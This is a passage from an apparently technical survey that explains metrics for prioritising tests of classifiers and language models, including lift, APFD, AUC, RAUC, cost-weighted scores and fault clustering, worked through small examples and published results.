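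Equal lifts can therefore describe very different results. Suppose two procedures each run 100 tests from large pools and both have a lift of 2. If half the tests in the first pool fail, random testing finds 50 failures on average and the procedure finds 100, the maximum possible. If 5% of the tests in the second pool fail, random testing finds 5 failures on average and the procedure finds 10. Random testing would find 10 or more failures in the second pool about 3% of the time, but would practically never find 100 in the first.

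A high failure rate on one task can also make precision and lift rank two tasks in opposite orders. The best procedure that Asgari and colleagues tried on the technical debt task found 126 failures in 200 tests, and the best on pairs of code fragments found 97. Precision was higher on technical debt (63% against 48%), but lift was lower (1.6 against 2.4), because random testing found 80 failures on technical debt and only 41 on the code pairs. Even a perfect procedure would have reached a lift of only 2.5 on technical debt, compared with 4.9 on the code pairs.

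In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) report lifts for two language models with very different failure rates. They ran each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, five times and set aside those that had produced an unsafe response. A ranking program then chose 10% of the remaining prompts for closer testing. A prompt counted as a hidden failure if it produced at least one unsafe response in 150 further runs.

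| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining prompts | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among them | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Prompts chosen | 493 | 561 |
| Hidden failures expected at random | 79 | 21 |
| Hidden failures found | 201 | 40 |
| Precision | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| Recall | 25.4% | 18.7% |
| Lift | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Highest possible lift | 6.2 | 10 |
| Test relative coverage | 40.8% | 18.7% |

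The two lifts are fairly close, but the ranking found 122 more hidden failures than expected at random for Qwen and only 19 more for Gemma. At 150 runs per prompt, each hidden failure took about 370 responses to find for Qwen and 2,100 for Gemma. The Gemma result is also less certain, with a 95% interval for the lift of 1.34 to 2.36. The ranking was much closer to perfect on Qwen, as measured by test relative coverage, which is each lift divided by the highest possible value.

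Lift can also fall below 1. Choosing the longest prompts gave a lift of 1.64 for Gemma but 0.82 for Qwen, where it found fewer hidden failures than a random choice would.

### Measures from research on random testing

Researchers who studied random testing of conventional software used three measures of their own. The formulas below are for tests drawn independently, so the same test can be drawn more than once.

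| Measure | Question it answers | Value for random testing |
|---|---|---|
| P-measure | How likely are b tests to find at least one failure? | 1 − (1 − θ)^b |
| E-measure | How many failures will b tests find on average? | bθ |
| F-measure | How many tests will it take on average to find the first failure? | 1/θ |

All b tests pass with probability (1 − θ)^b, so the P-measure is 1 − (1 − θ)^b. For the F-measure, the tester always runs one test, and with probability 1 − θ it passes and the search starts again. The expected number of tests, F, therefore satisfies F = 1 + (1 − θ)F, which gives F = 1/θ. The E-measure is the failure count averaged over repeated trials, so the studies of code models and agents that count failures at a fixed budget use it under another name.

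At θ = 0.25, five independent draws have a 76% chance of finding a failure. The chance is 81% if the tester draws from the pool of 20 without repeating a test, because the tester wastes no draws on tests that have already passed.

In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 73% of the experimental papers on adaptive random testing (ART) used the F-measure, 11% the P-measure and 1% the E-measure. A common criticism of the E-measure is that more failures doesn't necessarily mean more distinct failures or faults. Chen, Leung and Mak preferred the F-measure because testers normally stop at the first failure and fix the bug before resuming. Huang and colleagues consider the P-measure and E-measure more suitable for automated systems, which can run a batch of tests without stopping.

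The F-measure suits a program with one bug. The first failure gives the programmer something to investigate, and later failures from the same bug may add little. Fixing the bug changes the program's failure rate, so the old count of remaining failures no longer applies.

Language models often fail so frequently that finding the first failure sooner matters little. With random testing, the agent that failed 27.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks would produce its first failure in fewer than four tests on average, so even a perfect procedure would save fewer than three tests. The P-measure has the same problem, since 20 random tasks would include at least one failure more than 99% of the time. Developers also have good reason to continue testing after the first failure. In one task used by Yoon and colleagues, the model twice mistook a description of a company for a description of a building, apparently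 because the text mentioned locations. Seeing both errors makes it easier to recognise the pattern and add an instruction to the prompt.

In *Adaptive random testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) criticised earlier ART research for relying on simulations or on programs with unreasonably high failure rates. At a failure rate of 25%, halving the F-measure saves two tests, which may not justify the effort of choosing the tests.

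The number of tests to the first failure also varies greatly between trials. Chen, Kuo and Merkel show in *On the statistical properties of the F-measure* that it follows a geometric distribution when tests are drawn at random with replacement. At θ = 1%, the mean is 100 tests and the standard deviation is almost as large, while half of all trials find a failure within 69 tests. Estimating the mean to within 5% with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 trials, according to a standard formula given by Huang and colleagues.

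For procedures A and B, the F-measure reverses the verdict at 10 tests. A finds its first failure at test 1 and B at test 4, while a random order of the 20 tests takes 3.5 on average. B therefore scores slightly worse than random, although it finds all five failures by test 8. Huang and colleagues describe a variant that counts the tests needed to find the first m failures:

| Failures wanted | A | B | Random order, on average |
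|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 7 | 14 |
| 5 | 20 | 8 | 17.5 |

A is the better choice for a tester who needs up to three failures, and B is better for one who needs four or more. This variant suits a developer who wants enough examples to see a pattern and can let the number of tests vary.

The original F-measure is still useful for language models when failures are rare and a single one would stop a release. In the AIRBench experiment, 0.63% of Gemma's responses were unsafe. At that rate, a tester running randomly chosen prompts once each would check about 160 responses on average to find the first unsafe one, so a procedure that needed only 20 would save checking about 140 responses.

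## Detection curves and the numbers that summarise them

A detection curve plots the number of failures found, or their share of the total, against the number of tests executed. It shows what a procedure finds at every budget, while a failure count at a budget of 5 or 10 covers only that budget. To draw the curve, a tester goes through the tests in order, moving one step right for each test and one step up for each failure. In the plot below, the letters mark the curves of procedures A and B from the earlier example, and a star marks a point that lies on both.

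```
failures
5 |                       B  B  B  B  B  B  B  B  B  B  B  B  *
4 |                    B                       A  A  A  A  A
3 |        A  A  A  *  A  A  A  A  A  A  A  A
2 |     A        B
1 |  A        B
0 |  B  B  B
     1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16 17 18 19 20
                            tests executed
```

The curves meet at a budget of 6, where both procedures have found three failures. A has found more at every budget from 1 to 5, and B has found more at every budget from 7 to 19.

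If one procedure's curve never dropped below the other's, that procedure would be at least as good at every budget, and every measure in this section would rank it at least as high when all tests use the same amount of the budget. When curves cross, the measures differ mainly in how they weight the budgets where A leads against those where B leads.

### Average percentage of faults detected

Rothermel and colleagues introduced the average percentage of faults detected (APFD) for regression testing. Yoo and Harman give the standard formula:

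APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TFₘ)/(nm) + 1/(2n)

Here n is the number of tests, m is the number of faults that the whole suite reveals, and TFᵢ is the position of the first test that reveals fault i. Later tests that reveal the same fault do not change TFᵢ.

APFD is the area under a detection curve whose axes both run from 0 to 1, with straight lines joining the points. A fault first revealed by the test at position TF raises the curve by 1/m. This rise counts in full for the n − TF later tests and by half for the test that reveals the fault, because the line slopes upwards during that test. The fault therefore adds (n − TF + ½)/(nm) to the area, and summing over all m faults gives the formula.

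Yoo and Harman reproduce a small example with five tests and ten faults. Test C reveals seven of the faults and test E reveals the other three. Running C and then E gives an APFD of 1 − (7 × 1 + 3 × 2)/50 + 1/10 = 0.84. Running E and then C gives 0.76, because the first test reveals only three faults and the second reveals the other seven.

Studies of classifiers and language models often treat each failing input as a separate fault. The formula stays the same, but m becomes the number of failing tests and TFᵢ the position of the i-th failing test. In the five-test example, every test reveals at least one fault, so every test counts as a failure. All 120 possible orders then score exactly 0.5, and starting with C no longer improves the score.

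For procedures A and B, with n = 20 and m = 5:

APFD of A = 1 − (1 + 2 + 3 + 15 + 20)/100 + 1/40 = 0.615

APFD of B = 1 − (4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8)/100 + 1/40 = 0.725

B has a higher APFD than A because APFD gives every budget the same weight, even though A has found more failures at every budget below 6. Recall averaged over all 20 budgets is 0.64 for A and 0.75 for B, which is each procedure's APFD plus 1/(2n). A's lead summed over budgets 1 to 5 is 9 failures. B's lead summed over budgets 7 to 19 is 20, but a tester who can run only five tests gets no benefit from it.

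### Why the same score can mean different things

In a random order, a failing test is equally likely to be at any position, so its average position is (n + 1)/2. Putting this into the formula gives an expected APFD of exactly 0.5, whatever the failure rate. This assumes that each failure comes from a single test. If k > 1 tests reveal the same fault, the earliest is at position (n + 1)/(k + 1) on average, which raises the expected APFD above 0.5.

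The highest and lowest possible scores do depend on the failure rate. With one failure per failing test, the best order puts the failures at positions 1 to m, and the worst puts them at the last m positions. The sums of these positions are m(m + 1)/2 and m(2n − m + 1)/2, which give:

highest APFD = 1 − m/(2n) = 1 − θ/2

lowest APFD = m/(2n) = θ/2

Scores for the 20-test pool can range from 0.125 to 0.875. A perfect order scores 0.995 if 1% of the tests in a pool fail, but only 0.75 if half of them do. The highest possible score is also below 100% for conventional test suites. According to Yoo and Harman, the ideal order in an experiment by Rothermel and colleagues averaged 88.5%, and the best practical method averaged 74.5%. Comparing that method with 100% instead of 88.5% would make it look further from ideal than it was.

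A researcher can put APFD scores from different pools on one scale by subtracting the lowest possible score and dividing by the range:

rescaled APFD = (APFD − θ/2)/(1 − θ)

This gives 0.49/0.75 = 0.653 for A and 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 for B. The result is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, a standard measure for classifiers. An ROC curve is like a detection curve, but its horizontal axis shows the share of the passing tests that have been executed. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failing test comes before a randomly chosen passing one.

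Counting pairs shows why the two are the same. The i-th failure has TFᵢ − i passing tests ahead of it, so the total number of pairs in the wrong order is the sum of the failure positions minus m(m + 1)/2, the smallest sum possible. The pool has 5 × 15 = 75 pairs of a failing and a passing test. A puts 41 − 15 = 26 of them in the wrong order, so its AUC is 49/75 = 0.653. B puts 30 − 15 = 15 in the wrong order, so its AUC is 60/75 = 0.8.

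The rescaling can change which pool a procedure appears to do best on. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li and colleagues tested DuFP, which ranks inputs by how close the classifier came to choosing another answer and how unusual the input is. The failure rates and APFD scores below come from their results, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Pool | Failure rate | APFD of DuFP | Highest possible APFD | AUC |
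|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia (encyclopedia entries) | 1.0% | 0.956 | 0.995 | 0.960 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.6% | 0.909 | 0.977 | 0.929 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 7.5% | 0.875 | 0.962 | 0.905 |
| ImageNet-100 (photographs) | 11.2% | 0.874 | 0.944 | 0.921 |
| AGNews (news articles) | 6.6% | 0.863 | 0.967 | 0.889 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 19.7% | 0.788 | 0.902 | 0.859 |

DuFP's APFD is slightly higher on the clothing images than on ImageNet-100, but its AUC is 1.6 points lower. The ImageNet-100 pool has more failures, which lowers the maximum APFD any method can reach on it.

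The same effect makes it hard to compare ordinary inputs with altered ones. Li and colleagues also built pools in which half the inputs were adversarial, meaning altered to fool the classifier. DuFP's APFD on the clothing images dropped from 0.875 to 0.668 in the adversarial pool. The paper attributes lower scores on altered data to the classifier capturing the patterns in such data less well, but much of the drop may come from APFD's scale. If the classifier misclassified every altered image, about 54% of the pool would fail and no ordering could have an APFD above 0.73. DuFP's AUC would then be 0.86, not far below its 0.905 for ordinary images. If the classifier misclassified only 80% of the altered images, the AUC would be 0.80.

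AUC makes pools with different failure rates easier to compare, but it still summarises the ranking of the whole pool. Even an AUC as high as DuFP's 0.960 on DBPedia means that the average failure has 4% of the pool's passing tests, or about 2,700 inputs, ahead of it. Some failures come much earlier than the average, but the AUC doesn't show how many a tester would find in the first 200 tests.

### Cutting the curve off at a budget

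To concentrate on small budgets, a researcher can measure the curve only up to a budget b. The ratio of the area under the curve (RAUC) divides the area under a procedure's curve by the area under the ideal one, which puts every failure first. Let f(i) be the number of failures found in the first i tests, and F the number in the pool. Then:

RAUC at b = [f(1) + f(2) + … + f(b)] / [min(1, F) + min(2, F) + … + min(b, F)]

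In the first five tests, A's curve has heights of 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, which add up to 12. The ideal curve has heights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15, so A scores 12/15 = 0.8. B's heights are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, so it scores 3/15 = 0.2.

| Cut-off | RAUC of A | RAUC of B | RAUC of a random order, on average | Failures found by A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tests | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 3 and 2 |
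| 10 tests | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 3 and 5 |
| 20 tests | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 5 and 5 |

At 10 tests, A has the higher RAUC even though B has found all five failures and A only three. RAUC adds up the curve at every budget up to the cut-off, so A's early lead still counts. Their RAUCs don't become equal until the cut-off reaches 11, five tests after the curves cross. Even when the cut-off is set at the tester's budget, RAUC can therefore be higher for a procedure that finds failures earlier but has found fewer by the end of that budget.

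In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report RAUC for both the first 500 tests and the whole pool. They compared their own procedure, NCIP, with eleven established ones and random selection on 14 combinations of dataset and classifier. NCIP prioritises inputs whose predictions changed a lot between saved stages of the classifier's training. It had the highest RAUC in 13 of the 14 cases over the whole pool, but in only 9 over the first 500 tests.

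On one classifier of clothing images, a procedure called TDPR scored 0.655 over the first 500 tests, and another called NCIP scored 0.638. Over the whole pool, NCIP scored 0.931 and TDPR scored 0.904. These scores are averages over five runs. They imply that the average detection curves cross, because TDPR must be ahead at some budget up to 500 and NCIP must be ahead at some larger one. A tester who can label 500 images might reasonably choose a different procedure from one who can label thousands.

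A perfect order has an RAUC of 1 on any pool, but a random order's score depends on the failure rate. Over a whole pool, a random order scores (n + 1)/(2n − F + 1) on average, or roughly 1/(2 − θ). In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, random orders scored between 0.51 and 0.65 on ordinary data. On one set of altered images, random orders scored 0.915 and the best procedure scored 0.959. Someone who saw only the 0.959 could mistake a small improvement over random testing for an excellent result.

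Liu and colleagues also tried NCIP on two small language models, counting an output as a failure if it shared too little wording with a reference text. On one of them, GPT-2, NCIP scored 0.587 and the best procedure scored 0.596. If these figures cover the whole pool, a random order would score the same as NCIP if about 30% of the outputs were failures. Without the failure rate or a random baseline, it is hard to judge from 0.587 how useful the ranking was.

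When the cut-off b is no larger than F, the random baseline simplifies to an average RAUC of θ, which is 0.25 in the 20-test pool. B's score of 0.2 at a cut-off of 5 is therefore slightly worse than random, even though B has found more failures by then than five randomly chosen tests would on average. The score is low because B found both of its failures at the end of the five tests, when they could add little to the area.

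### Averaging test relative coverage

In *TestRank*, Li and colleagues average test relative coverage over budgets no larger than the number of failures in the pool. At these budgets, test relative coverage equals precision. A's precision is 100% after each of the first three tests, 75% after the fourth and 60% after the fifth, so its average is 0.87. B's precision is 0% after each of the first three tests, then 25% and 40%, so its average is 0.13.

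RAUC with a cut-off of 5 gave 0.8 and 0.2 for the same five tests. Averaged test relative coverage gives a wider gap because it puts more weight on the earliest tests. It divides by the budget before averaging, so a failure at test 1 raises the score at a budget of 1 from 0% to 100%. RAUC adds up the counts before dividing, which gives a budget of 5 five times as much weight as a budget of 1. A random order scores θ on average on both measures.

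Yang and colleagues chose averaged test relative coverage over APFD because their procedure, GraphRank, doesn't put the tests in a single order. GraphRank divides the budget into ten rounds and retrains its ranking program after each one, using the labels it has just collected. It retrains every 10 tests with a budget of 100 and every 100 tests with a budget of 1,000, so the first 100 tests can differ between the two budgets. To draw a detection curve for such a procedure, researchers have to run it from the start at each budget and plot the number of failures found at the end.

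An average that stops at the number of failures can still include large budgets. The *TestRank* paper recommends the measure as a guide to small budgets, but one of its pools had about 31,000 unlabelled images and a classifier that got about 30% wrong. That implies roughly 9,300 failures, so the average covers budgets up to about 9,300 labels. A tester who can pay for 200 labels would learn more from RAUC with a cut-off of 200, or from the failure count at 200.

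### Runs that miss some failures

APFD assumes that the tests reveal every fault counted. A tester who stops early will probably miss some, and leaving those out of the formula gives misleading results. Suppose a procedure runs five tests from the 20-test pool and finds only one failure, at the first test. With n = 5 and m = 1, its APFD is 1 − 1/5 + 1/10 = 0.9. A finds three failures in its first three tests, but the same calculation gives it only 0.7 because the two extra failures come later.

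Normalised APFD (NAPFD), which Qu, Cohen and Woolf introduced in 2007, corrects this. If a run of b tests finds a share p of all m faults, then:

NAPFD = p − (sum of the positions of the faults found)/(bm) + p/(2b)

This is the area under the detection curve up to b, and missed faults add nothing to it. When the run finds every fault, p is 1 and the formula becomes ordinary APFD. At a budget of 5, A scores 0.6 − 6/25 + 0.06 = 0.42 and B scores 0.4 − 9/25 + 0.04 = 0.08. The procedure that found only one failure now scores 0.18.

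The scores are low partly because five tests can't find all five failures until the last test. When each test reveals at most one failure and b is no larger than m, the highest possible NAPFD is b/(2m), which is 0.5 here. With 100 tests and 2,000 failures in the pool, it is 0.025. NAPFD is useful for comparing procedures on the same pool at the same budget, but RAUC is easier to read across different budgets because a perfect order always scores 1. Like recall, both require knowing the total number of failures in the pool.

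### Tests that differ in cost

Elbaum, Malishevsky and Rothermel (2001), in *Incorporating Varying Test Costs and Fault Severities into Test Case Prioritization*, pointed out that APFD suits only tests of equal cost and faults of equal severity. Their cost-weighted version, APFDc, replaces the number of tests on the horizontal axis with cost, and the number of faults on the vertical axis with total severity. If fault i has severity fᵢ, then:

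APFDc = sum over all faults of [fᵢ × (cost of the tests from TFᵢ to the end − half the cost of test TFᵢ)] / (total cost × total severity)

When all test costs and fault severities are equal, this gives the same result as APFD. A fault with a severity of 3 counts as much as three faults with a severity of 1 at the same position.

Suppose that three of the passing tests in the 20-test pool are long agent tasks that cost $10 each, while the other 17 tests cost $1 each. All failures are equally severe. B runs the three long tasks first, so it spends $30 before it reaches a failure. A leaves them until positions 16 to 18. B's APFDc is 0.31 and A's is 0.72, so accounting for cost reverses the ranking given by ordinary APFD. If the horizontal axis shows dollars, the curves don't meet until $34 of the $47 total has been spent.

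Researchers can take the costs for this calculation from the bill after the tests have run. Severity is harder, because someone has to decide how much worse one failure is than another. For the invitation template, accepting a dinner on behalf of someone who wanted to decline is clearly worse than adding an unwanted sentence, but it is hard to say whether it is three times as bad or thirty times. Yoo and Harman describe two severity scales that Elbaum and colleagues compared, one linear and one exponential. The exponential scale makes the score depend much more on when a procedure finds the few worst faults.

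A procedure that uses cost and severity to choose tests needs estimates of both before the tests run. *Historical Value-Based Approach for Cost-cognizant Test Case Prioritization* criticises earlier work for not making clear how to get these estimates, and proposes basing them on previous runs. This suits a team that reruns the same tests after every change, but a team with new tests would have to guess.

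### Pools with no failures and very small pools

APFD is undefined for a pool with no failures, because its formula divides by m, which is then zero. This matters in continuous integration, where programmers merge changes and rerun tests several times a day, and every test may pass in a given cycle. *Reinforcement Learning for Test Case Prioritization* (Bagherzadeh, Kahani and Briand, 2020) defines a failed cycle as one in which at least one test fails. Its ideal order puts failing tests first and breaks ties by running shorter tests earlier. This order exists even when every test passes, but then no order finds a failure sooner than any other.

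Researchers who average APFD over many cycles have to decide how to treat cycles with no failures. Giving each of them a score of 1 can hide poor performance. If 80 cycles out of 100 have no failures and a procedure does no better than random on the other 20, its average is about 0.9. Leaving out the 80 gives 0.5, which correctly describes how the procedure performs on cycles with failures. A study that leaves cycles out should also report how many there were, since a tester who rarely sees a failure gains little from a better test order.

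APFD can take only a few values when the pool is very small. If one of two tests fails, APFD is 0.75 when the failing test runs first and 0.25 when it runs second, so a random order has an even chance of getting the best possible score. If both tests fail, or if the pool has only one test and it fails, APFD is always 0.5.

Chance still matters in somewhat larger pools. With one failure per failing test, the standard deviation of a random order's APFD is:

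standard deviation = √[(n + 1)(n − m)/(12m)] / n

For the 20-test pool, the standard deviation of a random order's score is 0.115. A random order would score at least as high as A's 0.615 about one time in six, and at least as high as B's 0.725 about 3% of the time. If only one of the 20 tests failed, the standard deviation would be 0.29, so even a score of 0.9 would be weak evidence of skill. With 250 failures among 1,000 tests, the standard deviation would be 0.016.

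### What averages hide

Two procedures can have the same APFD and very different detection curves. If A's fourth failure moved from position 15 to position 4, its failures would be at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20. These positions add up to 30, the same as B's, so both procedures would have an APFD of 0.725 and an AUC of 0.8. But after four tests, A would have found four failures and B only one.

Ties between tests can also make a single score misleading. Suppose a judging model sorts the 20 tests into eight hard ones and twelve easy ones, without ordering the tests within each group, and all five failures are among the hard ones. If the failures come first, the APFD is 0.875, and if they come last in the hard group, at positions 4 to 8 as in B, it is 0.725. The average over all ways of breaking the ties is 0.8. Yoo and Harman report that Korel and colleagues recommended averaging over all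 the orders a method could produce, because even a method with no random steps can produce a different order if the tests are initially arranged differently.

Comparing a new procedure with the average of several older ones can exaggerate its advantage, because a tester would use the best of the older ones. Li and colleagues plot test relative coverage for DuFP against the average of each older family of procedures, such as those that rank inputs by the classifier's uncertainty. In their APFD results for ImageNet-100, the six uncertainty procedures average 0.858, which is 1.6 points below DuFP's 0.874. One of the six scores only 0.806, which pulls the average down. The best, which compares the classifier's two most likely answers, scores 0.870, less than half a point behind DuFP.

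### Matching the summary to the budget

A tester who knows the budget needs only the height of each curve at that budget. With a budget of ten tests, that means choosing B, even though A has the better RAUC with a cut-off of 10.

If the budget is uncertain, the tester can weight the number of failures found at each budget by the probability of having to stop there. Suppose testing stops after 5 tests with probability q and after 10 tests otherwise. A finds three failures either way, and B finds 2q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 3q on average, so A is better only if q is more than two-thirds. Choosing by APFD treats every budget from 1 to 20 as equally likely, and choosing by RAUC with a cut-off of 10 does the same for budgets from 1 to 10. Either can be a sensible choice if its assumption roughly matches what the tester expects.

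A researcher who publishes a comparison can't know what budgets its readers will have. Printing the curves, or scores at several cut-offs, lets each reader find the result for their own budget. Yoo and Harman describe an experiment in which Do and Rothermel compared six test orderings with enough time for 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the full run. Time limits affected the orderings differently, and hurt the tests' original order most.

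APFD is most useful when the tester will run the whole pool anyway and wants to start repairs before the run ends. A and B then differ only in how long the developers wait for the failures. If each test takes ten minutes, the average failure appears after 82 minutes with A and 60 minutes with B, and APFD ranks the procedures by this average. If the tests take different lengths of time, APFDc computed from running times ranks the procedures by the same average, except that it counts only half the time of the test that finds each failure. A developer who can start work with a single failure may still prefer A, which produces one after 10 minutes instead of 40. If nobody looks at the results until the run is over, the order makes no difference.

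## Counting distinct faults instead of failing inputs

The detection curves for procedures A and B rise by one step for every failing test, whatever caused the failure. Suppose a procedure runs 50 invitations whose recipients are undecided, and the model mishandles all of them. It scores 50, even though one extra sentence in the template might fix every failure. A procedure that finds 10 failures with 10 different causes scores only 10, although it gives the developer more to repair.

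Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) raise this objection about image classifiers in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They compare two subsets of the same size, one of which has more failures but less variety. Aghababaeyan's later *DeepGD* paper adds numbers to this example. Each subset has ten inputs, and the whole pool contains four faults. The classifier gets seven inputs wrong in the first subset, but many of these failures are close copies of one another. It gets four wrong in the second, each because of a different fault, so the second subset reveals all four faults.

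### How many similar failures are worth finding

Yoon and colleagues assume that finding several similar failures can be useful when testing a prompt. Faults in a prompt have no precise definition, so a second or third similar failure can still help the developer see the pattern. Standard adaptive random testing chooses inputs unlike any it has already run, because it assumes that similar failures point to the same fault and that finding it twice is a waste. To allow for repeated failures, one variant of Yoon and colleagues' procedure avoids only inputs similar to tests that passed. They did not test whether developers who see more similar failures write better prompts.

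Both positions are reasonable, because the value of another similar failure drops as they accumulate. The third may reveal the pattern, but the fiftieth probably adds nothing. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, suggest a score that allows for this. They call a recurring pattern of failures with a common mechanism a failure mode. If a procedure finds nₖ failures of mode k, then:

score = min(n₁, m) + min(n₂, m) + … over all the modes found

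Here m is the maximum number of failures counted per mode. Suppose five of the first subset's seven failures come from one fault and the other two from another, and the second subset has one failure from each of four faults.

| Most failures counted per fault (m) | First subset | Second subset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| No limit | 7 | 4 |

With m = 1, the score is the number of distinct faults, and with no limit it is the number of failures. A tester who thinks a developer needs three examples to understand a problem would slightly prefer the first subset. Huang, Jiang and colleagues use the formula to motivate their design but don't report scores on it.

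Any such score also needs someone to decide which failures belong together.

### Estimating faults by clustering failures

For image classifiers, Aghababaeyan and colleagues group the failures automatically and count each group as one fault:

1. Run the classifier on its training and test images, and keep every image it gets wrong.
2. Turn each of these images into 512 numbers with VGG-16, an existing image-recognition network whose internal values reflect features such as shapes and colours. Add two more numbers, for the true class and the class the classifier predicted.
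3. Reduce the 514 numbers to a smaller set with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together. With hundreds of dimensions, the points are so thinly spread that clusters are hard to find.
4. Apply HDBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for regions where many points lie close together. Each dense region becomes a cluster, and points in sparse regions count as noise.
5. Repeat with different settings, keep the settings that give the most compact and well-separated clusters, and inspect the result.

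Clustering the misclassified test images gave between 85 and 187 clusters for each of six combinations of dataset and classifier. Aghababaeyan and colleagues dropped between 3% and 9% of these images as noise, so a fault that affects only one or two images would probably disappear.

They checked whether the clusters behave like faults by trying to repair them one at a time. They added 85% of a cluster's images to the training data, retrained the classifier and tested it on the other 15%. They did this for the ten largest of one classifier's 187 clusters and the ten largest of another's 177. On average, the retrained classifiers got 67% and 69% of the held-out images right, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. The original classifiers had got all of these images wrong. The images in a cluster therefore seem to share something that retraining can fix, but the clusters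 are not cleanly separated, since repairing one also repaired more than a quarter of the images in the others. They did not check the small clusters, which make up most of the count and may be less reliable.

Counting clusters instead of failures changed one of the paper's findings. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the variety of images in a test set and the share that the classifier got wrong. When they counted clusters, more varied sets did better. For one classifier of handwritten digits, the correlation was between 0.26 and 0.37, depending on set size. The method may have helped produce this result, because they used VGG-16 features both to measure variety and to define the clusters. To look for a related problem, they clustered all the images, including those the classifier got right. Sets that covered more of these general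 clusters did not reveal more faults, which is somewhat reassuring.

### The fault detection rate

Aghababaeyan uses the clusters to define a fault detection rate:

fault detection rate = distinct faults found / (the smaller of the budget and the number of faults in the pool)

This is test relative coverage with faults in place of failures. The second subset in the illustration scores 4/min(10, 4) = 100%. A tester who ran only three inputs and found two failures from the same fault would score 1/min(3, 4) = 33%.

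The *DeepGD* paper's results for one classifier of small photographs, which has an estimated 187 faults, show how the rate changes as the budget grows. DeepGD selects varied images that the classifier is uncertain about. Each fault count below is the reported rate multiplied by its denominator.

| Budget | Denominator | DeepGD, rate | DeepGD, faults | Random, rate | Random, faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
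| 100 | 100 | 59% | 59 | 14% | 14 |
| 300 | 187 | 57% | 107 | 22% | 41 |
| 500 | 187 | 70% | 131 | 33% | 62 |

Like test relative coverage, the rate can fall as the budget grows. DeepGD's rate drops slightly between 100 and 300 tests, although it finds nearly twice as many faults. With random selection, few failures repeat a fault at a small budget. The classifier gets 17% of the pool wrong, so 100 random images contain about 17 failures, which come from 14 different faults. Repetition matters more for procedures that concentrate on one part of the pool.

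DeepGD measures variety with the same VGG-16 features that define the clusters, which may give it an advantage on this score. The advantage can't be large here, since DeepGini scored 54% at a budget of 100 using only the classifier's uncertainty.

Readers also have to check what a paper means by a fault. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) still uses the clustering method with its original settings, and calls comparisons based on failure rates highly misleading. Liu and colleagues (2026) define a fault as any input that the classifier gets wrong. Two papers can therefore both report "faults found" when one counts clusters and the other counts failing inputs.

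### Fault types

A simpler way to group a classifier's failures is by the true label and the predicted label. If the classifier reads a handwritten 7 as a 1, the fault type is 7 → 1. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) takes this definition from Gao and colleagues. With 10 classes, there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible types. Nobody has to choose an embedding or a minimum cluster size, so two researchers with the same failures will always get the same count.

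The types correspond only roughly to causes. A classifier might read a 7 as a 1 because the top stroke is short or because the image is blurred, and blur might also make it read an 8 as a 3. There can also be too many types to count usefully. With 1,000 classes there are 999,000 possible types, so almost every failure in a small test would count as a new one.

Rahman and Eisty scored several procedures on digits and clothing images altered to fool the classifier. Two of the procedures, KDE and DSA, favour images that differ from the training data. These two found the fewest failures overall but did best on fault types. In one comparison, KDE scored 0.18 for failures and 0.95 for fault types, while Rahman and Eisty's own procedure scored 0.95 and 0.39. The objection to counting failures predicts this reversal. But some of the paper's scores on both measures are above 1, which should be impossible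 for either ratio, so the exact figures are unreliable.

### Moving from images to free text

Fault types also work for prompts that ask a model to choose from fixed labels, such as "complaint" or "question". They don't work for multiple-choice questions if the labels are only letters, since choosing C instead of B means something different in each question. For the invitation template, a tester could record the user's intention and what the email did, giving types such as "decline → accepted" and "undecided → accepted". A person or judging model would have to read each email to determine what it did. An email that conveys the right intention but adds an unwanted paragraph would need its own category.

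The clustering method applies more widely, because only its second step is specific to images. For text, an embedding model can replace VGG-16 and turn prompts and outputs into numbers. The difficulty is deciding what to embed. If the tester embeds only the prompts, the clusters tend to follow topics, so wedding invitations end up together whatever went wrong with the replies. A developer can't check the clusters by retraining a closed model, but could try something similar by editing the template to fix some of the failures in a cluster. The developer would then check whether the other failures in that cluster now pass and whether failures in other clusters remain.

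The grouping settings can also decide which procedure scores higher. Suppose a pool has 12 failures in groups of 6, 3, 2 and 1. With a budget of 10 tests, procedure X finds one failure in each of the groups of 6, 2 and 1, and procedure Y finds one in each of the groups of 6 and 3. Assume that raising the minimum group size only removes the groups below it. X scores higher with a minimum of 1, finding three groups to Y's two, but Y scores higher with a minimum of 3, because only one of the groups X found still counts.

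| Smallest group that counts as a fault | Faults in the pool | Fault detection rate of X | Fault detection rate of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 100% |

X leads when a single failure can count as a fault, but requiring at least three failures per fault puts Y ahead, with no change to either procedure. Reporting the rate under several settings lets readers see whether a study's ranking depends on this choice.

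### ProbeLLM

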